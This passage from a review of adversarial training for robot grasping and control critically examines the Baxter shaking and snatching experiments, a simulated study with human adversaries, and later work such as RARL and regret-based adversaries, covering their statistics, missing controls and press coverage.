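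Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that a policy's success rate can change greatly between sessions. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after people reorganized the lab, it failed in all 8 further runs from the same starting positions. They therefore recommend that experimenters match the starting positions between policies, alternate the policies within one session and keep the person scoring the runs from knowing which policy is running. Pinto and colleagues don't report whether they did any of this, but they do give an explicit success criterion that is easy to check, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues found missing from many papers.

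The same 100 tries would have been more informative if spread over more objects, with fewer tries at each. Abuelsamen suggests 20 objects with five tries each for a first screening, and 93 objects for a claim about unseen objects that is accurate to ten points. The 2016 study was not unusually small for its field, however. In that 2026 survey, ten is still the most common number of real-robot tries per condition among the papers that report it.

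### The test counted lifts

The adversary was meant to teach the robot stable grasps, but the final evaluation only tested whether the robot could lift the object 30 cm. No adversary shook or snatched the object during this test, so none of the scores above measure how well the grasps resist one.

The weak-grip test comes closest. With a fifth of the normal force, a poorly placed grasp will slip under the object's own weight during the lift. But a grasp that fails only when pulled sideways would still pass.

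Pinto and colleagues had the equipment for a direct test. They could have applied the same fixed set of shakes to the grasps chosen by the baseline and by the adversarial network, and counted how many objects fell. Fewer falls could not then have been due to the adversary getting worse.

Adversarial labels raised the lifting rate even though the label formula trades some lifting for stability, possibly because stable grasps also tend to lift more reliably. Baxter's arm is inaccurate by a few millimeters, so Pinto and Gupta averaged the network's scores over neighboring patches to favor grasps that would still work if slightly misplaced. A grasp near the edge of an object will lift it when the arm is accurate and miss when it isn't. Detecting this weakness from ordinary labels takes many tries, whereas a shake may expose it on the first. If so, the adversary gave the network a finer measure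 of how good each successful grasp was, and the network chose better grasps even for plain lifting.

This would fit the water guns, which can be held badly in many places, but not the hand tool, where the adversarial networks did worse. Trading lifting for stability could cause such a loss, but so could four unlucky tries. Pinto and colleagues have no measurement that would distinguish these explanations.

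### Which part of the training helped

The baseline and the adversarial networks differed in more than the adversary. The most important missing control is a network trained on the same number of random shakes. Random shakes occurred only at the start of the adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned adversary does better than a robot that shakes every grasp at random.

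The scores rose over successive rounds, from 43% to 52% and then 58%. Pinto and colleagues number the rounds from zero, which suggests that the first used random shakes and the next two used learned ones. But each round also added about 3,000 grasps, so the rise could come from better attacks or from more data.

All 15 shakes used the same mild acceleration, and grasps failed mostly because the grip was weak, so the choice of shake may not have mattered much. If nearly any shake could break a badly placed grasp, a random one would have exposed the weakness about as often as a learned one. The success rate of each shake would show whether this was the case, but Pinto and colleagues don't report those rates.

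The weak grip is another difference. The researchers describe full force and rubber-covered fingers as closer to the set-up of the earlier study, so the 40,000 random grasps, and perhaps the baseline's additional ones, probably came from a stronger and less slippery hand. The adversarial networks had 9,000 to 11,000 tries at 7 N, with the failures labeled 0, so they had practiced under the conditions of the weak-grip test and the baseline probably had not. Training at 7 N with no adversary might have produced part of the improvement. The adversarial networks also did better in the full-grip test, where the baseline had the more relevant experience, but the intervals for that comparison include zero once objects are the unit of analysis.

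The choice of grasps may also have favored the adversarial networks. In the adversarial rounds, the robot tried grasps that its own network rated highly, and about 7,900 of the 11,000 failed. Those failures are hard examples with or without an adversary, and Pinto and Gupta had already found that training on such self-chosen grasps helped more than training on random ones. Pinto and colleagues don't explain how the baseline's additional 16,000 grasps were chosen. If the robot picked them at random, the adversarial networks had better training data even without the shaking.

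Three more networks, each choosing its own grasps at 7 N for the same number of rounds, would separate these effects. The first would receive no attacks, the second random shakes with labels based on what happened, and the third random shakes with labels based on the adversary's predictions. The gap between the first network and the baseline would measure the effect of weak grip and self-chosen grasps. Comparing the other two with the first, and with the original method, would show how much shaking at all, predicting the worst shake and carrying it out each contributed.

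The snatching experiment also lacks its own control. The snatching network started from the one that had finished the shaking rounds, and Pinto and colleagues never trained a network on snatches alone or continued shaking for two more rounds. With weak grip, the score rose from 58% to 65% after training with snatching. Six objects gained one or two successes and none lost any, which is encouraging. However, a difference of 7 in 100 is well within the range of chance (p = 0.31), and the 2,000 additional grasps may have helped by themselves.

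### Opponents or parallel collectors

Pinto and colleagues conclude more broadly that someone who has two robots should set them against each other rather than have them collect grasps side by side. They are cautious in the abstract, writing that the adversarial setting "might be a better learning strategy", and firmer in the discussion of results. Their evidence is that 6,000 grasps with shaking gave a success rate of 52%, while 16,000 additional ordinary grasps gave 47%.

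That difference is 5 successes in 100, and its 95% interval runs from −9 to +19 points. The comparison of 52% with 47% also does not show how best to use a second robot, because the shaking adversary used the arm that already held the object and left the other arm free. Only the snatching rounds set one arm against the other.

It is fairer to compare the whole adversarial program with the baseline by arm time. If each grasp or shake counts as one unit, and each try in the snatching rounds as two because it occupies both arms, the program used about 9,000 + 2,400 + 4,000 = 15,400 units, against 16,000 for the baseline's additional grasps. With nearly the same arm time, the adversarial program reached 65% and the baseline 47%. This comparison supports the claim much better than the figures Pinto and colleagues chose, although the weak grip and the self-chosen grasps may explain part of the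 gap.

How well parallel collection competes depends on which grasps the second robot makes. If it makes more random grasps, parallel collection is a weak competitor. Pinto and Gupta saw only small gains in accuracy beyond about 20,000 tries, and the baseline had already passed that point before its additional data. If the second robot makes grasps that the current network recommends, each try helps far more. The earlier study worked this way, with both of Baxter's arms collecting grasps in parallel. Google's arm farm, which used a different kind of network, also kept improving up to 800,000 tries.

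Pinto's doctoral thesis, *Data Centric Robot Learning* (2019), presents adversaries as a way to get more out of limited data, because real robots are slow. The Baxter results fit this view better than they fit the claim about opponents. A robot can shake its own grasps, so two arms could each pick up an object, shake it and label the result, collecting attacked grasps in parallel. Pinto and colleagues compared a robot that attacks to one that only grasps, but not to two robots that each do both.

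## A user study: people pull objects from a simulated gripper

A robot needs a second arm to snatch objects from its own hand, but a person could do this instead. People also already know a good deal about how things slip out of a grip, which Pinto and colleagues' snatching network had to learn from about 700 attacks. Duan and colleagues, including Pinto, tried using people as adversaries at the University of Southern California (USC). They presented the study in November 2019 at IROS, a large robotics conference, where it was a finalist for the best-paper award.

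The whole experiment took place in simulation. Participants pulled on an object by pressing a key, which made the simulator apply a force, and they never touched a robot or a real object. Duan and colleagues call their method a "physical framework", but all the physics was simulated.

Earlier work with people in the training loop assumed that they would help the robot, for example by demonstrating a task. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a co-author of the study, thought this assumption unrealistic. In a press release from USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, he cited a Japanese study in which children behaved violently toward a robot in a shopping complex. If people will sometimes work against robots anyway, training might as well make use of that opposition.

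### Ten minutes at the keyboard

Twenty-five people acted as adversaries, five for each of five objects, which included a bottle, a stick and a machine part called a half-nut. The protagonist was a simulated Baxter whose network had already learned to grasp without an opponent. The seminar slides *Learning Human-Robot and Robot-World Interaction* (Duan, 2019) describe a tutorial of 10 trials followed by 50 rounds of training per person. The training took about 10 minutes.

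In each round the network chose a grasp from a camera image, and the simulated arm carried it out. If the grasp failed, the simulator reset the scene. If it succeeded, the participant looked at the grasp on the screen and pressed a key to pull the object up, down, left, right, inward or outward with a fixed force. The network then trained on whether the object came free or stayed in the gripper.

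The experimenters told participants to make the robot fail as often as they could, but didn't mention that it was learning. A participant who knew this could have spared weak grasps at first, so that the robot kept using them, and broken them later. That might have caused more failures in total, but it would have trained the robot poorly.

### Three kinds of training, tested the same way

Duan and colleagues compared the robots trained against people with two other kinds. One trained against a simulated adversary, a network that learned to attack while the robot learned to grasp. The other trained by self-supervision, with no adversary. The researchers expected training against people to produce better robots than either of the other methods.

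In the test, the robots made 50 grasps per object. Duan and colleagues counted how many grasps lifted the object, then applied a random disturbance and counted how many still held it. The second count measures stability directly, and the Baxter experiments of 2016 did not include it.

The table gives averages over the five objects, calculated here from the scores that Duan and colleagues report for each object. The last column, also calculated here, is the second figure divided by the first.

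| Training | Success before the disturbance | Success after the disturbance | Share of lifted objects that stayed in the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adversary | 67.2% | 47.2% | 70% |
| Simulated adversary | 59.2% | 46.8% | 79% |
| No adversary | 47.2% | 26.4% | 56% |

Training against people gave a grasp success rate about 20 percentage points higher than training without an adversary, both before and after the disturbance (p ≤ 0.001). It did not significantly beat training against the simulated adversary. The gap was 8 points before the disturbance and 0.4 points after it.

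Robots that had trained against people lifted objects more often, while robots that had trained against the simulated adversary kept hold of more of what they lifted. Compared with solitary training, human pulls multiplied the lifting rate by about 1.42 and the holding rate by 1.26, while the simulated adversary multiplied them by about 1.25 and 1.41. If people judged stability better than a learned network, one would expect robots trained against them to have the higher holding rate. But the holding rates don't cover the same grasps. A robot that lifts objects more often may be adding borderline grasps that a weaker robot would have failed to lift, and these will lower its holding rate.

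### One robot per object

Duan's slides give the main statistical result as F(16, 38) = 3.07, with Wilks' Λ = 0.19 and p = 0.002. It comes from an analysis that treats the scores before and after the disturbance together, and it concerns the interaction between training method and object, meaning that the benefit of a method depended on the object. Wilks' Λ is the share of the variation that this interaction leaves unexplained. With two scores per robot, it converts to F by

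F = [ (1 − √Λ) / √Λ ] × (e − 1) / h

with 2h and 2(e − 1) degrees of freedom. Here h is the number of degrees of freedom for the interaction, and e is the number left over to estimate chance variation.

Three methods and five objects give h = 2 × 4 = 8, which accounts for the 16. The 38 implies that e = 20. Since e is the number of trained robots minus the 15 combinations of method and object, the analysis covered 35 robots. Twenty-five of them trained against people, which leaves ten for the simulated adversary and no adversary, or one robot per object for each method. The formula then gives the expected F = 3.07, and the paper's table of results also has one row per object for each of these two methods.

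So each comparison sets an average over five people against a single training run, which can't show how much the outcome varies between runs. The analysis therefore estimates chance variation only from differences between the human-trained robots, and the p-values are calculated on the assumption that the other robots would have varied by the same amount. They may have varied less, because no differences between people were involved, or more, because a simulated adversary that happens to find good pulls early might train a much better robot than one that doesn't.

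Suppose that robots trained in the same way differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. This is not a pessimistic assumption, since testing on only 50 grasps contributes about 7 points by itself. The standard error is then 2 points for the average over 25 robots, about 4.5 for the average over 5, and about 4.9 for the difference between them. The 20-point advantage over solitary training is four times that last figure, so it is hard to attribute to chance. An 8-point difference is only 1.6 times as large, so the study could not have confirmed a moderate advantage of people over the simulated adversary, if there was one. For holding an object through a random disturbance, though, the averages do not suggest any advantage.

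### Where it pays to know the direction

The stick is the best argument for using a human adversary. It came loose only when someone pulled it along its axis, and a person who sees it clamped between two fingers will probably guess that direction immediately, while a network has to discover it.

The size of the person's head start depends on how many pull directions free the object. A stick can lie in line with two of the six pulls. If each of those two frees it from a certain grasp with probability 0.9 and the other four never do, a person who knows the weakness frees the stick 90% of the time and a random attacker 30% of the time. The learning adversary starts out close to the random attacker, but five random pulls would all miss the axis only 13% of the time. It should therefore find the weakness within the session, so the person's advantage is mostly in the early rounds.

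The early rounds make up a large part of a 50-round session. If the simulated adversary had as many rounds as the participants, and the robot lifted the object in about half of them, it had about 25 attacks to learn from, or about four for each direction. A person's prior knowledge helps a lot on that scale. It would help much less over 5,000 rounds, which would tire a person but are practical for a simulated adversary.

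The test also understated any benefit of targeted training. Its disturbance was random, so a grasp of the stick that failed whenever the disturbance was along the stick's axis, and never otherwise, would still survive two tests in three. If human adversaries did teach the robot to resist the worst pull, these scores would show only about a third of the improvement.

Almost any pull would free the loosely held bottle, so a random or barely trained attacker exposed the weak grasp about as well as a person did. For the half-nut, training made no difference, possibly because the pull was too weak or too strong to separate good grasps from bad ones, or because the network already grasped it about as well as it could. The average scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

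The results across objects suggest that a human adversary is useful when the weak direction is rare, visible to a person and would take a program a lot of time or resources to find. Simulated searches seldom take that much, because additional rounds use very little of either. Searches on a real robot do, because every round takes seconds and wears out hardware, but Duan and colleagues did not test a real robot.

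### Participants who didn't play to win

People are less reliable adversaries than a program instructed to maximize failures, which will keep trying to do so. Participants in the study tended to settle on one direction and repeat it, and they won mostly near the beginning. Repeating a direction does no harm while it is still the best one, but a person who keeps pressing the same key will miss a new weakness elsewhere, as would any adversary that never changes.

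One participant even stopped using pulls that had worked. This in effect helped the robot, because its weak grasps then earned the same label as firm ones. Boredom, curiosity about the other keys or sympathy for the robot could each explain the same key presses. Telling participants to make the robot fail did not guarantee that they would keep trying to do so.

The earlier example of a bottle, which the robot lifts more often by the neck but holds more firmly around the middle, shows how much half-hearted pulling the training can tolerate. If the participant uses the best pull in a share s of the rounds and a harmless one in the rest, with α = 0.5, the average label is 0.9 − 0.405s for the neck and 0.8 − 0.08s for the middle. The middle grasp has the higher label when s is above about 0.31. A participant who tries in half the rounds therefore still teaches the robot to hold the bottle around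 the middle, though with a smaller margin than one who always tries, while a participant who tries in a quarter of the rounds teaches it to hold the neck.

This calculation assumes that the two kinds of round are mixed. If a participant attacks well for 30 rounds and then gives up, the effect is different because the newest labels all come from the lenient period and reward whatever grasp the robot is using by then. This is harmless if the robot has already found a firm grasp, but otherwise it reinforces a weak one.

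Duan and colleagues could have protected the training from such lapses by taking the label from a network's predictions, as Pinto and colleagues did. A half-hearted pull would then produce a less informative example, but it would not give the grasp the highest label. However, a ten-minute session provides little data for learning to predict accurately.

After the session, participants generally agreed that the robot had learned during the study and that its performance had improved. Their answers were consistent across questions, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency. These ratings are weak evidence that the robot improved, because the participants were also attacking it. Someone who puts less effort into pulling will see the robot keep hold of the object more often and may well conclude that it has improved. The test against random disturbances avoids this problem.

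### An author as the opponent

Each participant had trained a robot on a single object. Duan and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether one network could learn to grasp several objects from adversarial pulls. One of the authors played the human adversary for 200 episodes.

| Training on several objects | Success before the disturbance | Success after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Human adversary (one of the authors) | 52% | 34% |
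| Simulated adversary | 28% | 22% |

This is the largest advantage for a person over a program in the study. The simulated adversary might struggle here because it has to learn which pull suits which object, while a person can see without extra rounds that a stick and a bottle have different weaknesses. If the robot lifted objects in training about as often as in the test, 200 episodes gave the adversary around 56 attacks, or about nine per direction across all the objects.

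But the author was an unusual opponent. Participants had a short tutorial and didn't know that the robot was learning, whereas the author knew the objects, the label rule and the purpose of the experiment, and had reason to hope the method would work. Even without any unfairness, someone who understands how the network trains will naturally choose informative pulls and won't start helping a weak grasp. The result shows what a skilled and committed adversary can do, but it may not apply to the participants in the user study, whose advantage over the simulated adversary was small and uncertain.

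The comparison also rests on one training run with each adversary. More test grasps would measure these two networks more precisely, but they can't show how well another network trained the same way would perform. To find out, several people, or at least the same author several times, would have to train a network from scratch, and the simulated adversary would need as many runs.

As in the user study, the network trained against the simulated adversary lifted fewer objects but kept a larger share of those it lifted, 79% compared with 65% for the author's network. This may be a coincidence, since the results come from single runs, but both experiments show it, and it doesn't fit the simple explanation that people are better at teaching stability.

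### Press reports of the study

Most readers will know the study from the figures of 52% and 28%. USC Viterbi's press release presented both as the result of training with a human adversary and concluded that robots "learn best from flesh-and-blood adversaries". The figures come from the experiment with an author as the opponent, before the disturbance. The press release did not mention the 25 participants, and its conclusion goes beyond what their robots showed. Nikolaidis explained the difference by saying that humans "can understand stability and robustness better than learned adversaries". This hypothesis is reasonable, and the data on the stick support it, but the averages for holding an object do not.

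The press release also compared the 52% with a success rate of 26.5% "with a human collaborator", but the study had no human collaborators. Its third group of robots trained alone, and the 26.5% most likely belongs to a robot trained this way in the experiment with several objects. In the *Wired* article *If You Want a Robot to Learn Better, Be a Jerk to It*, Simon (2019) gave the same number as the success rate "without the tough love", which is compatible with the paper. Electronics For You's *odd but interesting training method for robotic systems* repeated the press release's error.

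The study compared human opposition with no human involvement, so it doesn't show whether opposing a robot teaches it more than helping it. Testing that would have required another group of people who spent the same ten minutes showing the robot where to grip, or marking its grasps as good or bad. A reader of the press release could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the study found opposition more effective than help.

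In slides from March 2019, Duan concluded that the study of 25 users had verified both hypotheses. The statistical tests in those slides cover only the first, that training with a human adversary works better than training alone. The paper, which is the more reliable source, states that the second was not supported.

Simon added two caveats that are missing from the shorter accounts. The whole study took place in a simulator, which never reproduces friction and contact exactly, so a skill learned there may not transfer to a real arm. The participants also worked within set rules. Nikolaidis made the same point in the press release, saying that a person who simply breaks the gripper will teach the robot nothing.

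### People and real robots since 2019

Nikolaidis hoped to have the system working on a real robot arm within a year, but no published study appears to show it working on one. People do pull on real robots in later research, but at a different stage or for a different purpose.

People most often pull on objects during the final test. In *RL-100* (2025), a system that learns manipulation tasks by trial and reward on real robots, people tugged at towels while the finished policy folded them and twisted a part against the robot's hand while it was unscrewing the part. The policy succeeded in 90% of the towel runs and all of the unscrewing runs, and averaged 96% over all disturbances. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports, without success rates, that its robots picked an object up again after people forced the gripper open. The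 robot in Duan and colleagues' study had to choose one grasp and could do nothing more, whereas these robots can respond to a disturbance and try again, so they have less need of a grasp that never fails. In both studies the disturbances came after training, so the robots did not learn from them.

One reason to keep people out of training is the risk to the hardware. *LiRA* (2024) trained a real walking robot against programmed disturbances, automatically weakening them until about the middle of training and then strengthening them. During debugging, an excessive disturbance tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. A person pulled the robot's body in four directions only after training, to test what it had learned.

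People disturb objects in a real gripper to collect training data for slip detectors, which are networks that use touch-sensor data to detect when an object starts to move. In *Learning to Detect Slip through Tactile Estimation of the Contact Force Field* (2023), operators nudged and rotated held objects by hand, taking care not to damage the sensor's soft surface. *Vision and Tactile Robotic System to Grasp Litter in Outdoor Environments* (2024) used one twist and two straight movements per object. These disturbances are physically very close to those that Duan and colleagues had people apply on a screen, but they include twisting, which was unavailable to Duan's participants. However, the data train the network to detect whether an object is currently slipping and do not affect where the robot grasps it. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people interfere with a real robot's task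 while it gathers training data, but another person is steering the robot.

The group's next study moved away from using people as adversaries. In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), again including Pinto and Nikolaidis, built a platform on which a person watches a simulated agent learn and makes its task harder or easier. The aim is to keep the task neither too hard nor too easy, which directly addresses the problem of the broken gripper. The platform also gives the participant who eased off a useful role, because easing off at the right moment is part of the job.

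The closest example of training a real robot against human opponents comes from sport. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a robot arm that plays full games against people it has not played before. The researchers use the games to find gaps in its skills, train it further in simulation to close them, and then have it play again. Human opponents bring knowledge that is hard to replace, but they would not sit through the thousands of repetitions that the simulator provides. The same approach would suit grasping, with a few people pulling objects from a real gripper and a simulated adversary practicing the pulls that worked.

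## Simulation studies: two policies trained against each other

The Baxter robot made one decision per round. Walking or driving takes hundreds of successive decisions, and a disturbance can come at any point. This lets the protagonist recover from a push, but it also lets the adversary wait until a push would do the most damage.

Researchers train robots for such tasks with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward to improve a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. This takes a very large number of trials, so most of it happens in simulators, and a policy that works on a simulated floor may fail on a real one. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues proposed training policies against an adversary to prepare them for that difference. They called the method Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), and most later studies of two competing policies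 try to improve on it.

### Treating a simulator's errors as forces

Suppose a simulator gives a robot's torso the mass m, but the real torso is heavier by Δm. If the legs push the torso up with force F, its upward acceleration a follows from

(m + Δm) × a = F − (m + Δm) × g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Moving the extra mass to the right-hand side gives

m × a = F − m × g − Δm × (g + a)

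Without the last term, this is the equation for the simulated torso. The real torso therefore moves up and down exactly as the simulated one would if an extra force of Δm × (g + a) pushed it down. For one extra kilogram, that force is 9.8 N at rest and 14.8 N while the torso accelerates upward at 5 m/s². Pinto and colleagues use friction as their example. A floor with more friction than the simulated one acts like an extra force at the point of contact, opposing the motion.

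Engineers can't list every way a simulator might be wrong, but training against an adversary can cover errors they haven't listed. If a policy can do its task under the worst force the adversary is allowed to apply, it can also do it under any error that amounts to a force within that limit. This holds only if the adversary can push where the error would act and actually finds the worst force. The later studies show that adversaries often fail to find it.

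The adversary also changes which situations the protagonist practices. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which can be high even when the policy fails badly in rare conditions. One alternative is to maximize the average over only the worst few percent of conditions, but random sampling seldom produces them. An adversary steers the simulation toward them, and raising its maximum force produces worse cases, much as lowering the percentage would.

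### Taking turns over many steps

At every time step, both policies observe the robot's state, such as its joint angles and speeds, and act. The protagonist receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum at each step. Calculating the game's exact equilibrium would take far too long, so Pinto and colleagues freeze the adversary and train the protagonist for a number of updates, then freeze the protagonist and train the adversary, and repeat. Both policies start as random networks, whereas the Baxter protagonist had learned to grasp before it faced an adversary.

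They tested RARL on five standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with no adversary, each from a different random start. The table gives the total reward, with one standard deviation, of the best policy from each group when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best policy, no adversary | Best policy, RARL |
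|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart) | Center of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Center of the body | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |
| Hopper (a single leg) | Foot | 3614 ± 2 | 3590 ± 7 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

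The best RARL policy scored 7% higher than the baseline on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The pendulum task was so easy that both methods reached the maximum score.

The best of 50 runs depends partly on luck, however. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of ordinary runs on Walker2d produce a policy that walks stably. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL matched ordinary training on the pendulum and did better on every other task. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from run to run, so RARL made training more reliable there without improving the best result.

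To test the original idea, Pinto and colleagues changed the physics after training, varying the mass of the pole or torso and the friction of the ground. The reward of the ordinary policies fell sharply as friction moved away from its training value. RARL policies lost less, and they also did better for most combinations of altered mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary had pushed only the feet and could not have imitated a heavier torso directly, so the improvement must come from a generally steadier gait.

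The adversary's behavior was easy to interpret. When the pole was leaning and the cart stood still, it pushed the pole farther over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to stay underneath and might run off the end of its track. With Hopper, it pushed sideways while the foot was in the air and lifted the foot slightly on landing, which reduced the foot's friction with the ground.

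As in the 2016 experiments, the other policies trained with no disturbance, so the results don't show how much a learned adversary helps compared with random pushes. None of the five tasks involved picking anything up.

### Two arms and one block

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020) returned to tabletop manipulation in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*. They simulated two arms on opposite sides of a table. The protagonist has 50 time steps to pick up a block and move it to a goal position, on the table or in the air, while the adversary tries to prevent this. The adversary can move freely from the first step, limited only by its reach and strength, whereas Baxter's second hand could only pull at an object that the first hand already held.

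The protagonist earns a reward only when the block reaches the goal, which random movements almost never achieve. Jian and colleagues therefore used hindsight experience replay, which turns a failed attempt into a successful example by treating the place where the block ended up as the goal. Otherwise, the two policies take turns training, as in RARL. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary agent with the second arm locked in place.

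Against the trained adversary, the protagonist succeeded in about 50% of attempts and the ordinary agent in about 30%. When the second arm moved at random, the protagonist succeeded in slightly more than 64% of attempts, and the ordinary agent did slightly better. If each figure came from 50 attempts, as in the study's other experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the protagonist's 20-point advantage against the trained adversary runs from about 1 to 39 points.

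Jian and colleagues describe two typical tactics of the adversary. When the block started near its side, the adversary reached the block first and pushed it off the table ("stealing"). When the block started near the protagonist, the adversary stretched its arm across the protagonist's path ("hindering"). The adversary sometimes also pushed away a block that had already reached the goal, and the protagonist sometimes pushed the adversary's gripper aside to get at the block.

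Stealing and hindering both succeed before the protagonist has gripped anything, so they don't train it to grip well. The 2016 snatching adversary could win only by finding weak grasps, whereas an adversary with more options found easier ways to win. The protagonist may have learned to move quickly and push past an obstacle, but the success rates don't show whether it held the block more firmly.

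Their other task involved D'Claw, a three-fingered claw that had to turn a three-armed object by 180°. Here the adversary disturbed the claw's own joints by adding its movement to each command. A disturbance of size 1.0 can be as large as the largest command. They trained the policies in simulation at size 0.6, then ran them on a real claw, with 50 attempts per setting.

| Disturbance | Training | Size 0 | Size 0.5 | Size 0.8 | Size 1.0 |
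|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | With adversary | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Random | Without | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Targeted | With adversary | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Targeted | Without | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These results are the clearest evidence among these studies that adversarial training in simulation can help a real robot. The protection depended closely on the adversary's budget. The protagonist withstood most targeted attacks below the size it had trained with, but almost none slightly above it. It withstood random disturbances well beyond that size.

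### Overfitting to one opponent

The two-arm result is weaker than the success rates suggest, because the protagonist had practiced against the adversary it faced in the test, while the ordinary agent had never faced an adversary.

Vinitsky and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating adversarial training from several random starts and then swapping the opponents, so that an agent from one run faced an adversary from another. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own and very poorly against any other. The reward at the end of training, which researchers would normally report, therefore greatly overstates how well these agents perform, because it is measured against their own adversary. Agents trained against three adversaries kept most of their performance after the swap, and in further tests they were consistently more robust than agents trained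 against one. Applying this test to the two-arm task would have required only a second training run.

A protagonist can easily overfit to a single adversary because the adversary's best choice seldom changes. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that in a zero-sum game the largest permitted disturbance is almost always the most damaging. The adversary settles on it, and the protagonist learns to compensate for a constant maximum push, so it may do worse when the push weakens.

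Ma and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay in its lane or change to another on an empty three-lane road, while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. They trained the car with RARL and with neural fictitious self-play. In the second method, each player trains against an average of everything its opponent has done so far, so the protagonist can't rely on the adversary's latest behavior.

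Each method was combined with two kinds of adversary. One was rewarded only for disrupting the protagonist, and the other also earned a bonus at each step when its disturbance stayed below the maximum. Early in training, a weak push disrupts the protagonist as much as a strong one, so the second adversary pushes weakly and collects the bonus. Once weak pushes stop working, it earns more reward by giving up the bonus and pushing harder.

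Of the four combinations, three did worse overall than an ordinary policy, earning less reward and leaving the road more often. Only the car trained with both the averaged opponent and the bonus did better. It never left the road under extreme random disturbances or when a new adversary trained against it. It was also safer than the ordinary policy when the researchers limited how fast the simulated steering could turn or varied the distance between the axles, though it earned slightly less reward. Ma and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so part of the ranking may be luck, but the result suggests that adding an adversary can make a policy less robust.

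### Opponents too strong to learn from

In the driving study, some protagonists failed early and never recovered. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows an extreme case of this. A car on a ramp has to merge onto a highway before the ramp ends, and the adversary controls how aggressively a car in the main lane accelerates. After about 20 rounds of training, a zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane so that merging was impossible. The protagonist's reward fell to its minimum and stayed there, and its final policy drove into the end of the ramp.

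Stealing the block creates the same problem if the block leaves the table before any arm could have reached it.

Huang and colleagues change what the adversary aims for. It maximizes

w × (−R) + (1 − w) × V

where R is the protagonist's total reward, V is the highest reward that any policy could earn under the same disturbance, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. They estimate V by training another agent in the same conditions. At w = 1, the adversary is purely hostile. At w = 0.5, it maximizes half of V − R, known as the protagonist's regret.

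Suppose success with the block counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the adversary pushes the block away before any arm could reach it, V and R are both 0, so the regret is 0. If it pushes the block away slowly enough that a faster arm could have reached it, V is 1 and R is 0, so the regret is 1, the maximum. Maximizing regret therefore leads the adversary to choose challenges that the protagonist fails but could learn to meet.

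The method also trains the two policies as a Stackelberg game, with the protagonist as the leader. Each update to the protagonist accounts for how the adversary would respond, whereas ordinary alternating training assumes that the adversary stays the same. This calculation needs second derivatives, and the computation they require grows with the square of the number of network weights. In the merging task, the protagonist learned to cross the main lane and move straight into the far one. Over five training runs, it earned far more reward than protagonists from ordinary or zero-sum training at various levels of aggressiveness from the other car, and its results varied less. When Huang and colleagues kept the new objective but used simpler alternating updates, training was less stable, so the leader's update also helped.

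Reddi and colleagues limit the adversary's rationality instead. A temperature sets how often the adversary picks its best attack. It starts high, so the first attacks are nearly random, and the algorithm lowers it only while the protagonist's average reward stays above a threshold, until the adversary is fully rational. They compared this method with others on 15 simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. They tested the finished protagonists against a new adversary trained to defeat them, and also without an adversary but with altered masses, friction and similar properties. Against the new adversary, RARL scored 5.7% lower than an ordinary agent, and limited rationality scored 4.2% higher. With altered properties, RARL scored 10.1% higher than the ordinary agent, and limited rationality scored 48.7% higher.

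They also applied the same kind of schedule to the adversary's maximum force while keeping the adversary fully rational. That version scored 14.7% lower than the ordinary agent on the first test and 3.3% lower on the second. In these tasks, the protagonist learned more from a strong opponent that often chose badly than from a fully rational one that was at first too weak. This result is relevant to grasping, where experimenters have controlled the difficulty through force. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze against the wind. When trained against an adversary with limited rationality, it learned to brace one leg against the ground while walking with the others, and it withstood wind four times as strong as in training. When trained with RARL, it never learned to reach the goal.

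*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also regulates the size of the disturbance, without an explicit penalty. Its adversary maximizes the protagonist's accumulated errors divided by the sum of the squared disturbances. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the errors more than quadruple. A fully hostile adversary would push harder for any increase in the errors.

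Lee and Lee trained 20 policies per method to balance poles on a cart, then tested them with a constant sideways push. On the harder task, with two poles joined end to end, a push of size 4 made their policies fall in 8% of runs, while policies from the other main methods fell in 54% to 100%. A push of size 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, made theirs fall in 78% of runs, against at least 87% for the rest. Training with random pushes gave only part of the benefit. On the easier single pole, RARL and ordinary training had lower costs than Lee and Lee's method under the largest push, although the differences from the best method were not statistically significant.

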